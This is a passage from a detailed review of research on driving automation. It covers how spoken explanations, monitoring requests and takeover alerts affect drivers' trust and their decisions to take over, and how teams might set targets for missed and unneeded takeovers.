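Drivers in the fog experiment needed about 635 metres of clear road to overtake safely. All 12 drivers without speech overtook too early, as did 9 of the 14 who heard the voice alone. The voice reduced risky overtaking from 100% to 64%, a smaller improvement than at 200 metres. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.04. The paper's figure of 35% for drivers in the voice group who waited until visibility reached 800 metres includes the four who never overtook. Only one driver in that group overtook safely.

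The voice kept advising against overtaking after it had become safe. At 800 metres, it told drivers that "without risk overtaking is not possible", and at 1,100 metres it still mentioned "a certain risk potential". This kind of message prevented risky takeovers, but it could also discourage safe ones.

It is unclear how often this happened. Five people in the voice group were still waiting when visibility reached 800 metres, and four of them never overtook. Five were also still waiting in the co-driver group, which heard the same words, but four of them did overtake. Everyone in the group without speech had already overtaken, so nobody knows how many drivers would have overtaken at that point without the voice.

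A commuter who heard such warnings on clear days might stop believing them and then ignore them in thick fog. Hock and colleagues suggest telling drivers the actual visibility and the distance they need to overtake. A message such as "You can see 200 metres, and overtaking needs 640" gives drivers a reason they can check, and it wouldn't discourage them from overtaking when they can see far enough.

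The experiment also gave drivers an unusually strong reason to overtake. The researchers paid them by distance, so someone who stayed behind the slow car received €6 and someone who overtook as early as possible received €9. Drivers who crashed or sped lost only the bonus. Participants said boredom and the money had strongly influenced them. Without the payment, fewer drivers in every group would probably have overtaken, and those who heard the voice might have been less impatient to begin with.

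The car handled the whole drive correctly, so every takeover that the voice prevented was unneeded. The researchers did not test whether the drivers who waited would have braked if the car had failed. The voice might have made them more reluctant to take over for any reason, which would be a criterion shift in signal detection terms. All three groups rode in the same cautious car, so the results cannot show how speech would work in a more aggressive one.

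### What the car is doing, or why

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared messages about the car's action with messages about the reason for it. In a simulator, 64 students drove a 12 km course in a car that braked by itself when debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared. One group heard no message. The other three groups each heard one message: "Car is braking" (which the researchers call a "how" message), "Obstacle ahead" (a "why" message), or "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead".

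Students who heard the reason, with or without the action, rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable. Those who heard both felt the most anxious but drove best, running over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for students who heard only "Car is braking". The researchers suggest that the action-only message made students feel the car was in charge, so they became passive and steered less carefully. If this is right, the same message could make a Level 2 driver slower to take over.

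However, the evidence for this is weak. The researchers analysed six measures of safe driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and only road-edge excursions differed significantly. The published statistic (*F*(1, 60) = 6.92) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, but the usual strict correction for six measures would require one below 0.0083. The students also steered throughout, so they never took over from automated steering.

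Giving the reason can still help in practice. A driver who hears "Truck ahead" instead of "Slowing down" can look for the truck at once, without first working out why the car is slowing. She also learns what the car has detected, which she needs to know to supervise it.

A friendlier style may hide some of this information. In *Conversational voice agents are preferred and lead to better driving performance*, 24 people drove a simulated Level 3 car with agents that spoke tersely or conversationally. Both agents used the same words for takeover requests, but their other messages differed. For example, the terse agent said "Exit ahead", and the conversational one said "We are entering a new road."

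Seventeen of the 24 drivers liked a conversational agent best. Takeover times were almost the same, between 1.40 and 1.46 seconds. Drivers kept a steadier lane position at roadworks after hearing the conversational style. But when the researchers paused the simulator and asked about the surrounding traffic, drivers with a conversational agent answered less accurately. The researchers suspect that these drivers relied on the agent to tell them what mattered. The wording may also have contributed, because several terse messages named something on the road ahead, while their conversational versions described what the car was doing.

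### Before or after the action

An explanation given after the car has acted may come too late to reassure the driver. *Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 32 people, who each took four drives in a simulated Level 4 car. The car explained its actions seven seconds beforehand in one drive and within a second afterwards in another. In a third, it explained what it planned to do and then asked for permission, and in the fourth it gave no explanations.

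People trusted the car most when it explained itself in advance. Averaged over the two timings, explanations did not raise trust compared with silence. The researchers suggest that timing may explain why earlier studies disagreed, since those that found a benefit gave the explanation before the car acted. Asking permission did not raise trust ratings further, and people judged the car that asked to be less intelligent than the one that explained its plan. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they placed those two about equally high.

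The comparison is flawed because the events differed between the drives. In the drive with advance explanations, the car slowed for an oversized vehicle, changed its route to avoid traffic and stopped for a police vehicle. In the drive with later explanations, it changed lanes around a truck that had stopped abruptly. A sudden lane change might lower trust regardless of when the car explains it.

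The researchers told participants not to take over, and none did. An advance explanation could still prevent takeovers by drivers who are unsure whether the car has detected a hazard. In the truck example, the early-braking car starts to brake 50 metres from the truck while closing at 11.1 metres per second. If it says "Truck ahead, slowing" seven seconds before braking, it is still about 128 metres away, and the driver learns that it has detected the truck well before she would start to worry.

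If the car announces every slow vehicle this way, silence is also informative. A driver who hears nothing at 128 metres has seven seconds' more warning than one who waits to see whether the car brakes. This works only if the announcements are consistent and the driver still listens to them after months of commuting. The car might also announce the truck and then fail to brake, in which case the driver may wait longer to take over than she would have without the announcement.

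Short messages matter more when there is less time. The explanations in the fog experiment suited a car following another at a steady speed, but one that started when the car was 4.5 seconds from the truck would still be playing at impact. The terse agent's messages about ordinary road events, such as "Exit ahead", took about one second.

Drivers also need time to use what they hear. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studied how people respond to a car's spoken suggestions when choosing a route, overtaking or avoiding a collision. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds, they took the suggestion into account and came close to the best choice by their own values. With less time, they tended to choose the cautious option whatever the car suggested. An explanation meant to stop a driver from braking unnecessarily may therefore have no effect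 if it comes in the last three seconds.

### Speaking unprompted or waiting for a question

Drivers who find explanations tiresome might prefer to ask for them. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) compared proactive and on-demand explanations in a simulated Level 3 car with 30 drivers. Both agents said what was happening. The proactive agent gave the reason in the same message, while the on-demand agent gave it only if the driver said "more information". Everything the agents said was accurate for half the drivers, and one piece of information in three was wrong for the other half.

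Eighteen of the 30 participants preferred the proactive agent. Those who preferred the on-demand agent liked its brevity and the sense of control, but others worried about having to ask questions while a takeover was due. Nine participants never asked for more information, and only three asked about more than four events. Relying on drivers to ask is also a drawback for supervision, because a driver who has misunderstood the situation may not realise that she needs to ask.

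Drivers were free to refuse takeover requests. With the on-demand agent, those who heard inaccurate information complied less often than those who heard accurate information (*p* = 0.035). With the proactive agent, accuracy made no significant difference to compliance. Taylor and colleagues conclude that fuller explanations led drivers to trust the inaccurate agent as much as the accurate one.

That conclusion rests on only 9 refusals out of 240 requests. The published test statistics fit the following pattern, with nobody refusing more than once in a drive:

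| Drivers who refused a request | Inaccurate information (15 drivers) | Accurate information (15 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First drive, proactive agent | 3 | 2 |
| Second drive, on-demand agent | 4 | 0 |

An exact test comparing four refusals with none gives a p-value of about 0.10. The proactive agent also always came first, because the researchers wanted drivers to know what information they could ask for later. Drivers who heard inaccurate information refused about equally often in both drives. The gap between the groups opened mainly because the other group stopped refusing, possibly because of practice. Refusing had no consequences, since the car then avoided the obstacle by itself.

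A car could also explain only selected events. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested this in *When2Talk* with 41 passengers in a simulated fully automated car. In one set of rides, the car explained every event immediately. In the other, it spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, following fixed rules based on the event and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. With selective speech, passengers felt less interrupted (2.14 out of 7, down from 3.71) and their trust did not change, but they found the communication less useful (3.71, down from 4.51).

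Two of the six situations resemble Level 2 driving because the passenger was watching the road, and the selective version stayed silent in both. Passengers felt less interrupted but did not find silence significantly more appropriate than speech. When a pedestrian crossed, usefulness fell from 4.71 to 2.39. One participant said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event."

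People who already trusted automated cars viewed the selective version more favourably. A car that learned from its driver's reactions when to stay quiet would therefore tend to withhold this evidence from the most trusting drivers, who may need it most.

### When the explanation is wrong

*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a thesis, points out that researchers know much less about wrong explanations than about good ones. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, drivers who heard inaccurate information took 2.45 seconds to take over after a request, against 1.54 seconds for the others. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres in the extra 0.9 seconds. The researchers suggest that drivers spent this time checking what the agent had told them. Checking is sensible when the agent is often wrong, but it takes time the driver may need. Trust ratings again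 did not differ significantly.

An explanation can also reveal mistakes that the driver would never otherwise have noticed. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) gave 39 people rides in a simulated Level 4 car with vague or detailed spoken explanations. The detailed explanations could reveal that the car had misidentified another road user, for instance by taking a van for a bus, while the vague ones hid all such mistakes.

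Passengers became more anxious when detailed explanations revealed the car's mistakes. But vague explanations did not make them feel safer than detailed ones that revealed very few mistakes. Hiding mistakes therefore had little benefit even for passengers, and a Level 2 driver has more use for the information. If she hears that the car often misidentifies vehicles, it may be appropriate for her to trust it somewhat less.

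How the software produces an explanation limits which mistakes the explanation can reveal. Omeiza and colleagues used a decision tree, which reaches a decision through a series of simple tests. The software predicted the car's next action, traced the tests that led to the prediction, and built a sentence around the most important ones. When the prediction was wrong, it could fall back on fixed rules and the simulator's record of the scene. A car on a real road has no such record, so if its sensors miss a truck completely, the explanation can't mention it. The driver may therefore hear about harmless mix-ups between vans and buses but not about a truck the car is about to hit.

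Drivers may sensibly follow a voice that is often wrong if ignoring it could be disastrous. Zhang and colleagues value a choice by weighting its outcomes by how often the car's suggestions are right:

value = *p* × (outcome if the suggestion is right) + (1 − *p*) × (outcome if it is wrong)

Suppose the voice advises against overtaking. The driver rates overtaking at −10 if the advice is right and +2 if it is wrong, and rates waiting at 0. If the voice is right 67% of the time, overtaking has an expected value of about −6, so waiting is the better choice. Overtaking becomes worthwhile only if the voice is right less than one time in six. A designer therefore cannot treat a driver's decision to wait as evidence that the explanations are accurate.

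### Combining speech with a driving style

Searches found no experiment that varies both driving style and speech. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) came close in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*. They showed 270 people online videos of a car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking hard, with a rational explanation, an emotional one or none. The videos varied the car's maneuver but not how assertively it drove.

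Explanations probably affect drivers differently in cautious and aggressive cars. In a cautious car, they would mostly make drivers press the accelerator less often, and pressing it rarely prevents a crash. In a car that brakes late, the driver is more likely to wonder whether it has detected a truck ahead. Reassuring her makes her brake less often, including in some cases where the car has failed and she needs to brake.

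The same reassurance is also riskier in the late-braking car. A driver who hears "Truck ahead, slowing" may wait until the car's usual braking point before deciding that something is wrong. She would then have only about a second left to brake after reacting. Spoken explanations are therefore a poor way to make late braking acceptable in a car that needs supervision.

A direct test would compare early and late braking, each with and without speech, and include two kinds of deliberate failure. In one, the car would fail to detect the truck and stay silent, which would show whether drivers notice a missing announcement. In the other, it would announce the truck but not brake, which would show how long drivers wait for it to brake.

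## Alerts that ask the driver to watch or take over

Alerts ask the driver to do something, unlike explanations, which give her a reason to leave the automation on. On the way to the truck, a car might first play an attention reminder because she has let go of the wheel. It might then play a monitoring request because it is nearing a stretch where it often needs help, and finally a takeover request because it cannot handle the situation there.

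| Alert | What triggers it | What she must perceive | What she must decide | What she must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention reminder | Her hands or eyes have left the driving task | The reminder itself | Whether to stop what she is doing | Hold the wheel or look at the road |
| Monitoring request | A place or situation where takeovers are likely | The road, and anything the car might mishandle | Whether the car is coping | Watch, prepare, and take over only if necessary |
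| Takeover request | The car has reached a limit | The hazard and the traffic around it | Whether to brake, steer or both | Take control, often within seconds |

A driver can respond to an attention reminder without learning anything about the road, so a quick response doesn't show that the driver is ready to take over.

The full sequence of alerts suits a Level 3 car, whose driver is allowed to read between them. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, so a monitoring request only reminds her to do so. She also cannot count on a takeover request, because a Level 2 car often fails to detect that the driver needs to take over.

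### Acting on alerts and relaxing in silence

An alert system affects the driver even when it gives no alert. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguishes compliance from reliance, using the example of a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can stop an aircraft's engine. A pilot complies by acting when the warning comes on, and relies on it by taking no precautions while it is off. Compliance makes sense if there is usually a hazard when the alert is on, and reliance makes sense if there is usually no hazard when it is off.

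Some invented figures show how errors affect each response. A car meets 1,000 slow or stopped vehicles, and 20 of these encounters need a takeover. Its detector scores the danger in each encounter and sounds an alert when the score passes a threshold. The table compares a low and a high threshold for the same detector:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards announced (of 20) | 19 | 16 |
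| False alarms (of 980) | 103 | 19 |
| Alerts that are right | 16% | 46% |
| Hazards met in silence | 1 | 4 |
| Silences that are right | 99.9% | 99.6% |

With the low threshold, about five alerts in six are false. If the driver starts to ignore one alert in five, she will miss about four of the 19 hazards the car alerts her to. Lu and colleagues cite driving experiments in which frequent false alarms had this "cry wolf" effect.

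With the high threshold, the driver has better reason to act on an alert, but the car gives no alert for four hazards. She is unlikely to learn from experience to expect them, because no driver could notice whether the absence of an alert is correct 99.9% or 99.6% of the time. If she watches the road only when the car alerts her, she will miss all four. Changing the threshold can reduce either false alerts or missed hazards, but only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better detector.

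Most experiments on takeover requests cannot measure the danger of relying on alerts, because they include no hazard without an alert. Nearly all drivers take over when told to, so the results can differ only in how quickly and how well they do it.

Drivers may rely on the car less after it fails without alerting them. *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, by the German vehicle-testing company DEKRA, describes an experiment in which drivers at first spent 35% of a ten-minute period monitoring the drive. The share rose to about 44% after a takeover request and to 54% after a failure without one. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between drivers who received an unfounded request and those who received an understandable one.

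### When a monitoring request comes first

Lu and colleagues' test of monitoring requests at zebra crossings is one of the few to include both empty crossings and a missing alert. A car can issue a monitoring request 12 seconds ahead because it needs only a map and its own position, but it can't issue a takeover request until its sensors detect a pedestrian.

The researchers analysed the driving of 38 people who played tablet games in a simulated Level 3 car. Each person drove once with both monitoring requests and takeover requests and once with takeover requests alone, in varying order. Pedestrians appeared at two of the five crossings in each drive. In a final drive, the car issued a monitoring request but no takeover request, although pedestrians were crossing.

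| | Takeover request only | Monitoring request, then takeover request | Monitoring request only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with pedestrians in which drivers braked | 74 of 74 | 76 of 76 | 35 of 38 |
| Average time to brake once a pedestrian was visible | 2.30 s | 1.86 s | 2.37 s |
| Average minimum time-to-collision | 2.56 s | 2.83 s | 1.98 s |

The first column leaves out a driver who deliberately didn't brake, to see whether the car would. The second and third rows leave out the three drivers who failed to brake in the final drive.

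Drivers braked at only one of the 114 empty crossings they approached after a monitoring request, so the requests caused almost no unneeded takeovers. When drivers received both a monitoring request and a takeover request, they braked 0.44 seconds sooner, which takes an extra 13 km/h off the car's speed when braking at 8 m/s². They did not brake significantly more gently.

Trust was also higher with both alerts. Confidence in the system averaged 84 out of 100, compared with 75 for takeover requests alone, and 31 of the 38 people preferred having both.

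In the final drive, three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians while watching the road with their hands on the wheel. All three said afterwards that they had expected the takeover request and relied on it. Because the sample was small, the true share of drivers who would crash this way could be from about 2% to 21%. The other drivers braked about half a second later than they had after the second takeover request in the drive with both alerts, even though practice should have made them faster. Lu and colleagues suggest that drivers had learned to respond to the request instead of to the pedestrians.

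This failure is more relevant to Level 2 than the faster braking is, because a monitoring request temporarily gives a Level 3 driver the job of a Level 2 driver, which is to watch the road and act without being told. The same failure could occur in a Level 2 car whose collision warning has always sounded in time. It seems less likely in a car that has never warned its driver, because the driver has no alert to wait for.

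The half-second gain in braking may not carry over to Level 2 drivers, because it came from interrupting people who were playing games. A Level 2 driver who is already watching the road has less to gain, though one who is looking at her phone might benefit as much.

### Alerts tested at Level 2

Experiments with partial automation also find that alerts speed up drivers' responses. In *Countermeasures to Detect and Combat Inattention While Driving Partially Automated Systems*, 24 people drove a simulator through six scripted automation failures, some with a warning cue, and reacted substantially faster when they got one. Driving did not differ significantly between visual, audible and tactile cues, or between simple and complex ones, but a study this small could easily miss a modest difference.

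The researchers knew when the automation would fail, so they could time the cues to the failure. A production car will not issue a takeover request if its radar has missed a truck, and a better-designed sound would not help in that case.

A car can avoid this problem by prompting the driver before anything goes wrong. NC State's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025), a university news article, reports experiments with such prompts. *Driving engagement in partially automated driving* describes them as short on-screen messages with a brief sound. The prompts improved how well drivers took the wheel when necessary, even when the messages were unrelated to driving. Bai, one of the researchers, suggests that the prompts kept drivers' workload at a suitable level.

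The prompts did not help drivers who were busy with a demanding task unrelated to driving, so they may help most when a driver is bored but still looking ahead. The results cover only how well drivers took over, so they don't show whether prompts also cause unneeded takeovers.

### How much lead time to give

Lead time is the time between a takeover request and the car reaching the hazard or its operating limit. Huang and Pitts (2022), in *Takeover requests for automated driving*, compared lead times of four and seven seconds. Drivers given four seconds took over faster but less well. The review by Liang and colleagues describes the same pattern across earlier research. Drivers with more time use some of it to look around before acting, so a slower takeover may be better.

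An earlier takeover request lets a driver brake less hard. The car is closing on the truck at 11.1 metres per second and issues a request five seconds before impact. A driver who takes two seconds to respond can avoid contact by braking at 1.9 m/s², but one who takes four seconds must brake at 5.6 m/s². If the request comes seven seconds before impact, the slower driver also needs only 1.9 m/s². The braking required for a given response time is the same at any level of automation, but response times vary with the level because they depend on what drivers were doing before the alert.

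Very long lead times cause a different problem. If the car issues the request before the driver can see any reason for it, she may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as lead time rises above what the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. They propose adjusting it to the situation:

lead time = predicted takeover time + safety buffer

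Takeover times are difficult to predict. Average times in the reviewed studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. In another, where drivers were reading, young drivers took an average of 3.61 seconds and old drivers 4.33 seconds.

When a car can predict well in advance where automated driving will end, such as at a motorway exit, it can split the takeover request into stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested this with 32 people in a simulated Level 3 car, comparing a single request with a sequence of information, warning and command. With the sequence, drivers looked at the road and took over sooner, reported less mental workload and trusted the car more. Drivers who waited for the final command before responding benefited most.

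Staging the alert did not help drivers in an experiment reported in *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (2023) by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US road-safety charity. Each of the 54 participants drove at Levels 0 to 3 with one of two designs. The staged design showed a text message and added a beep about five seconds later. The immediate design gave a spoken instruction and a visual message at once. Drivers took over slightly faster with the immediate design at every level, but not significantly so. After the Level 1 takeover, drivers with the staged design braked harder and varied their speed more. Trust was the same with both designs.

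The difference may be due to when drivers first heard an alert. The staged design began with a silent message, which a driver looking elsewhere could miss for five seconds. The wording also differed, with the spoken message telling drivers exactly what to do, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of staging. When there is time for two stages, designers should still make the first one audible.

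### How urgent the alert should sound

Drivers can hear an alert wherever they are looking. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) tested alerts in prototype cars on test tracks and found that the most effective ones included something drivers could hear or feel. Their experiments covered both Level 2 and Level 3, so this finding is safer to apply at Level 2 than most simulator results. In another experiment from Liang and colleagues' review, drivers on a phone call took over in 2.56 seconds after a visual request and 2.11 seconds after a visual request with sound.

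The alert that gets attention fastest may not produce the best takeover. *A user study of directional tactile and auditory user interfaces* compared sound and vibration in a simulator with 36 drivers. Sound redirected attention faster, but after vibration, drivers ran off the road less and had slightly fewer collisions.

*Beyond Beeps* (Kim, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which takeover requests with faster pulses seemed more urgent but also raised stress. Its own experiment tested gentler alerts for planned takeovers. Twenty-four people did a memory task on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards fog, with a countdown on the main display. In one version, the music faded and the road noise grew louder between 30 and 10 seconds before the automation's limit. In the other three, only the music changed, only the noise changed, or neither did. All four versions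 ended with a beep 10 seconds before the limit.

Every driver took over in every version. With both changes, drivers on average first looked at the road 15.7 seconds before the limit and took over with 11.6 seconds left, before the beep. With unchanged sound, they looked up with 10.4 seconds left and took over with 8.3 seconds left. They also rated the version with both changes as more acceptable. Kim and colleagues did not measure trust.

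Road noise reached 78 decibels, while the beep was only 65, so loudness may explain much of the effect. The experiment also didn't test an ordinary chime at 30 seconds, so it shows that an early audible cue is better than none, but not that background sound is the best cue. Some participants never noticed the sound changes, which is tolerable when they have 30 seconds left and a beep will follow, but would be dangerous with only five seconds left.

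In *Similarity may be safer* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 49 people drove a simulated Level 3 car that gave spoken takeover requests in a dominant or submissive style. When the style resembled the driver's own personality, drivers redirected their attention sooner and controlled the car more steadily. Drivers took over faster at a traffic accident than at roadworks, but less steadily, and a matching voice reduced this loss of steadiness. The experiment varied the urgency of the situation rather than of the voice, so it doesn't show that an urgent voice makes takeovers worse.

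The evidence supports gentle sounds for planned takeovers and a conspicuous sound, backed by vibration or a visual signal, when the driver has only seconds to take over. It doesn't support making every alert sound urgent. If faded lane markings and a stopped truck trigger the same alarm, the driver can't tell from the sound whether she needs to brake.

### How often to repeat alerts, and how much annoyance to accept

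Drivers learn from repeated alerts, but not always what the designer intended. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people through their first month of driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The car measured steering force to check whether the driver was holding the wheel. If it detected none, it flashed a visual reminder, then added tones, and finally slowed down and disabled automated steering for the rest of the trip.

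The drivers received 3,858 reminders in about 19,600 km on Autopilot, or one every 5 km. In 98% of cases, they responded before the first tone. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of reminders that escalated fell by an estimated 64%, an apparent improvement in compliance, while the rate of reminders that stayed at the visual stage rose by 26%. Around those visual-only reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities.

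Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car reminded them to watch it. In Meyer's terms, they complied with the reminder when it came and relied on its absence to mean they didn't need to act. The study had no group without reminders, so drivers might have paid even less attention without them. It also did not measure whether the reminders changed how often drivers took over, and steering just enough to stop a reminder is not a takeover.

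Varying the interval between reminders would make their timing harder to learn, though Mueller and colleagues did not test this. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest varying how many monitoring requests lead to a takeover request. Drivers may wait for the takeover request if every monitoring request leads to one, as three drivers in their study did, but they may stop looking up if almost none do. No experiment has found the best proportion.

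*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, from IIHS, a US safety institute funded by insurers, reports a survey of people who regularly used Level 2 systems. Some found attention reminders annoying, but the vast majority found them helpful and said they felt safer with them. These opinions can't show whether the reminders prevented crashes, but they suggest that drivers will tolerate alerts whose purpose they understand, which weakens annoyance as an argument against alerts.

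Drivers have more reason to resent false alerts. In about half of the Autopilot cases that stayed at the visual stage and had usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to register. A sensor that detects touch could prevent many of these false alerts and still alert drivers who have let go.

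## Designing supervision so that drivers step in when needed

Drivers can watch the road, hold the wheel and still fail to step in. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo (2018) had 106 people supervise a car that drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes on a test track. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation could not detect. In two of the three experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had told them that they might have to avoid objects in the lane, and the car had reminded them to look ahead whenever they looked away too much.

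### Seeing the obstacle and waiting

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos of these 76 drivers to find when each one reacted. The car was travelling at up to 70 km/h. The object first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the vehicle in front, and reappeared about 3 seconds (60 metres) ahead. After the event, drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it. The table leaves out four drivers with middling ratings, none of whom crashed.

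| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |
| First sign of surprise (median time before the object) | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Hands on the wheel, for those who began with hands off | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Began to steer | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Braked | 1 | 4 |

Low-trust and high-trust drivers noticed something unusual at about the same time, but at 70 km/h the low-trust drivers began steering 37 metres from the object and the high-trust drivers only 21 metres away. The high-trust drivers seem to have been reluctant to act more than slow to notice. Of the drivers who crashed, about half never steered, none braked, and 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

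Eight of the 30 drivers who met the car, an inflatable dummy, hit it, about the same share as hit the garbage bag. A driver might reasonably choose to run over a bag instead of swerving, but that would not explain the crashes into the car. The link between trust and crashing may be weaker than the table suggests, because drivers who had just crashed might have reported high trust to explain why they had not acted.

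Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to how often they crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to. With so few drivers, the rule could have lowered the crash rate by up to 17 percentage points or raised it by up to 25. It may still help in other emergencies. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers coped better with a car drifting out of its lane if they had to hold the wheel after ignoring reminders.

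Drivers are right to leave the automation alone when the car is already avoiding the obstacle. *Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do, with 36 people in a car that an experimenter controlled from the back seat. After about two hours on public roads, the participants moved to a test track, where the car was in Level 3 mode and they did not have to watch the road. The vehicle ahead revealed a cardboard box, and the car braked or swerved at about 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²) to avoid it. Of the 34 people with usable video, 11 reached for the wheel or the brake and 2 took over, both safely.

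The two situations look much the same from the driver's seat for the first second or so. The vehicle ahead moves aside, an obstacle appears, and the driver has to judge whether the car is responding. The Volvo drivers who waited to find out had about three seconds in total. A design that makes it obvious sooner whether the car is responding would help both drivers who should step in and those who should not.

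### How long a failure keeps drivers alert

Experiencing a failure makes drivers more careful, but perhaps only briefly. After the low-risk and high-risk drives described earlier, Ebinger and colleagues gave their 40 participants a third drive, in which the simulated Level 3 car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Half the participants experienced this early in the drive and half late.

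Trust fell about as much after an early failure (31%) as after a late one (35%). In the early-failure group, trust was already rising again 10 seconds after the second swerve ended. These drivers also watched the road more when the car failed, but went back to their videos about as quickly. By the end of the drive, they were monitoring no more than at the start.

At Level 3, drivers are allowed to return to a video, and the car had resumed driving properly. The same pattern would be more worrying at Level 2. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies of Level 2 systems, describes Japanese simulator experiments in which trust also tended to recover after a period without errors. Manufacturers therefore can't count on an occasional fright to keep drivers attentive for months.

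### When stepping in makes things worse

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a person inside. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's first findings, published in July as *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver engaged Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) in a 30 mph (48 km/h) zone. It went straight on at a junction where the street ended and traffic had to turn right.

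*Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The recovered data are consistent with this, showing that the software was on and the driver was overriding it. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

It is also unclear whether he meant to take over. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out. If so, the override was not a decision about the car's driving. The article also reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches might suggest an impatient driver, but they do not explain why anyone would press the pedal to the floor on a short residential street, and the NTSB's preliminary report does not mention them.

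Deliberate takeovers can cause harm too, especially when the driver interrupts an emergency manoeuvre. Britten and colleagues review simulator experiments on this. In one, drivers chose to intervene in 16% to 26% of hard braking manoeuvres, and some of these interventions led to collisions. In two others, the researchers required drivers to take over. Drivers who took over during an emergency lane change tended to leave the lane dangerously or hit an obstacle, and those who took over during emergency braking tended to brake too hard or change lanes needlessly.

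The two interventions on the test track were safe, but the manoeuvre there was much gentler than an emergency stop. A driver who grabs the wheel at 0.3 g has more room for error. Two people are also too few to show how often such interventions go wrong.

### What crash records can show

Data from a crashed car can show whether the automation was on, how fast the car was going, and which pedals the driver pressed. In the Texas case, these data changed the likely explanation from a software failure to the driver's input. Earlier investigations of crashes involving Level 2 systems instead pointed to drivers relying too much on the automation, according to *Preface to the Special Issue*, an introduction to research on driver monitoring.

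Crash records can't give a takeover rate, so they are a poor guide to which driving mode is safer. Suppose that in one year, drivers took over 10,000 times in one mode and a million times in another, and three crashes followed takeovers in each. The crash counts would be the same, although a takeover in the first mode was 100 times as likely to end in a crash. The records also can't show how many crashes the other takeovers prevented.

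Claims about what causes crashes have the same gap. The Department for Transport describes a study in which misuse, such as using a phone or driving on unsuitable roads, occurred in nearly 60% of safety-critical events. To tell whether misuse raised the risk, we need to know how common it was in ordinary driving. If drivers misused the system 60% of the time there too, the figure would not be evidence that misuse was dangerous.

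UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), an international set of rules for approving Level 2 systems, defines a driver override as a temporary intervention with the brake, accelerator, gear selector or steering. A log that records takeovers only when automation switches off could therefore miss an override like the one in Texas. Manufacturers should record the size and duration of every override, as well as every time the system switches off.

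### Set separate targets for missed and unneeded takeovers

To avoid rewarding inaction, a team can first set a limit on missed takeovers, then compare unneeded takeovers only among designs that meet it. If the team simply counted takeovers and treated fewer as better, the drivers in the Volvo experiments who hit the object without steering would score best.

Testing the first target takes many drivers, because each can be surprised only once. If 59 drivers in a row avoid a planted obstacle, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such drivers would hit it. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% would, the team needs 299 drivers and no crashes. Those results would apply only to that obstacle and to drivers with that much experience of the car. The Department for Transport notes that many studies involve a single drive or brief exposure, which is too short for habits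 to form. A manufacturer could invite owners back to a test track after six months, though they might be suspicious of anything unusual there.

A team that can't test 299 drivers should still run a smaller test and report the uncertainty. If none of 20 drivers crash, the true share of drivers who would crash could still be as high as 14%. A low takeover rate over millions of kilometres of driving cannot replace this test.

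The target for unneeded takeovers also needs to weight them by how dangerous they are. Tapping the accelerator after a bend takes the driver a moment's effort, but interrupting emergency braking or overriding the car at twice the speed limit may kill someone. Counting these takeovers equally would hide an increase in the dangerous kind.

### Limit how late any mode may brake

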